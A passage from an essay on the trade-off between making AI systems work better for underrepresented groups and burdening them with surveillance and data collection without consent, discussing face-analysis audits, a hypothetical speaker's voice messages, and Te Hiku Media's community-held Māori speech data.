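Including more people in training data also means collecting more about them. Rolf and colleagues acknowledge that targeting a group for data collection can burden it with surveillance or bypass its consent. They cite face analysis, where an audit found that commercial programs were less accurate for some groups. The companies then collected more data and reduced the errors. Greater accuracy helps someone whose phone fails to recognize her, but it also makes it easier for the police or an employer to track her.

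Ines's voice messages are the best record of how she explains things. A company could collect them to make its model better at understanding people like her, but the recordings would also include her cousin and mother. She might get a better chatbot in return, or she might get nothing while the company sells the result. The poorer a group is, the less likely its members are to have the money for the product their data improved.

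A community can respond by collecting the data itself and deciding who may use them. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked speakers of te reo Māori to record themselves reading aloud, and used the recordings to build its own speech recognition system. It holds the data as a guardian for the community and has refused to give them to large technology companies. The speakers knew what they were contributing to, and the first product served their own language.

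Keeping the recordings with the community addresses the complaint about consent better than it addresses the original problem, because the chatbots that most people use will not learn from the recordings unless the community and the companies agree on terms. The arrangement also depends on an organization that people trust to act for them. Māori speakers have a broadcaster, but people who are poor, share a phone and live in different towns usually have no equivalent, and a self-appointed representative could sell their data as readily as a company could take it.

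Some improvements need little or no new personal data. Nwatu and colleagues narrowed the measured gap by relabelling existing photographs, and Pouget and colleagues narrowed it by keeping pictures that an English-language filter would have discarded. The people in those photographs may still object to the use of their images.
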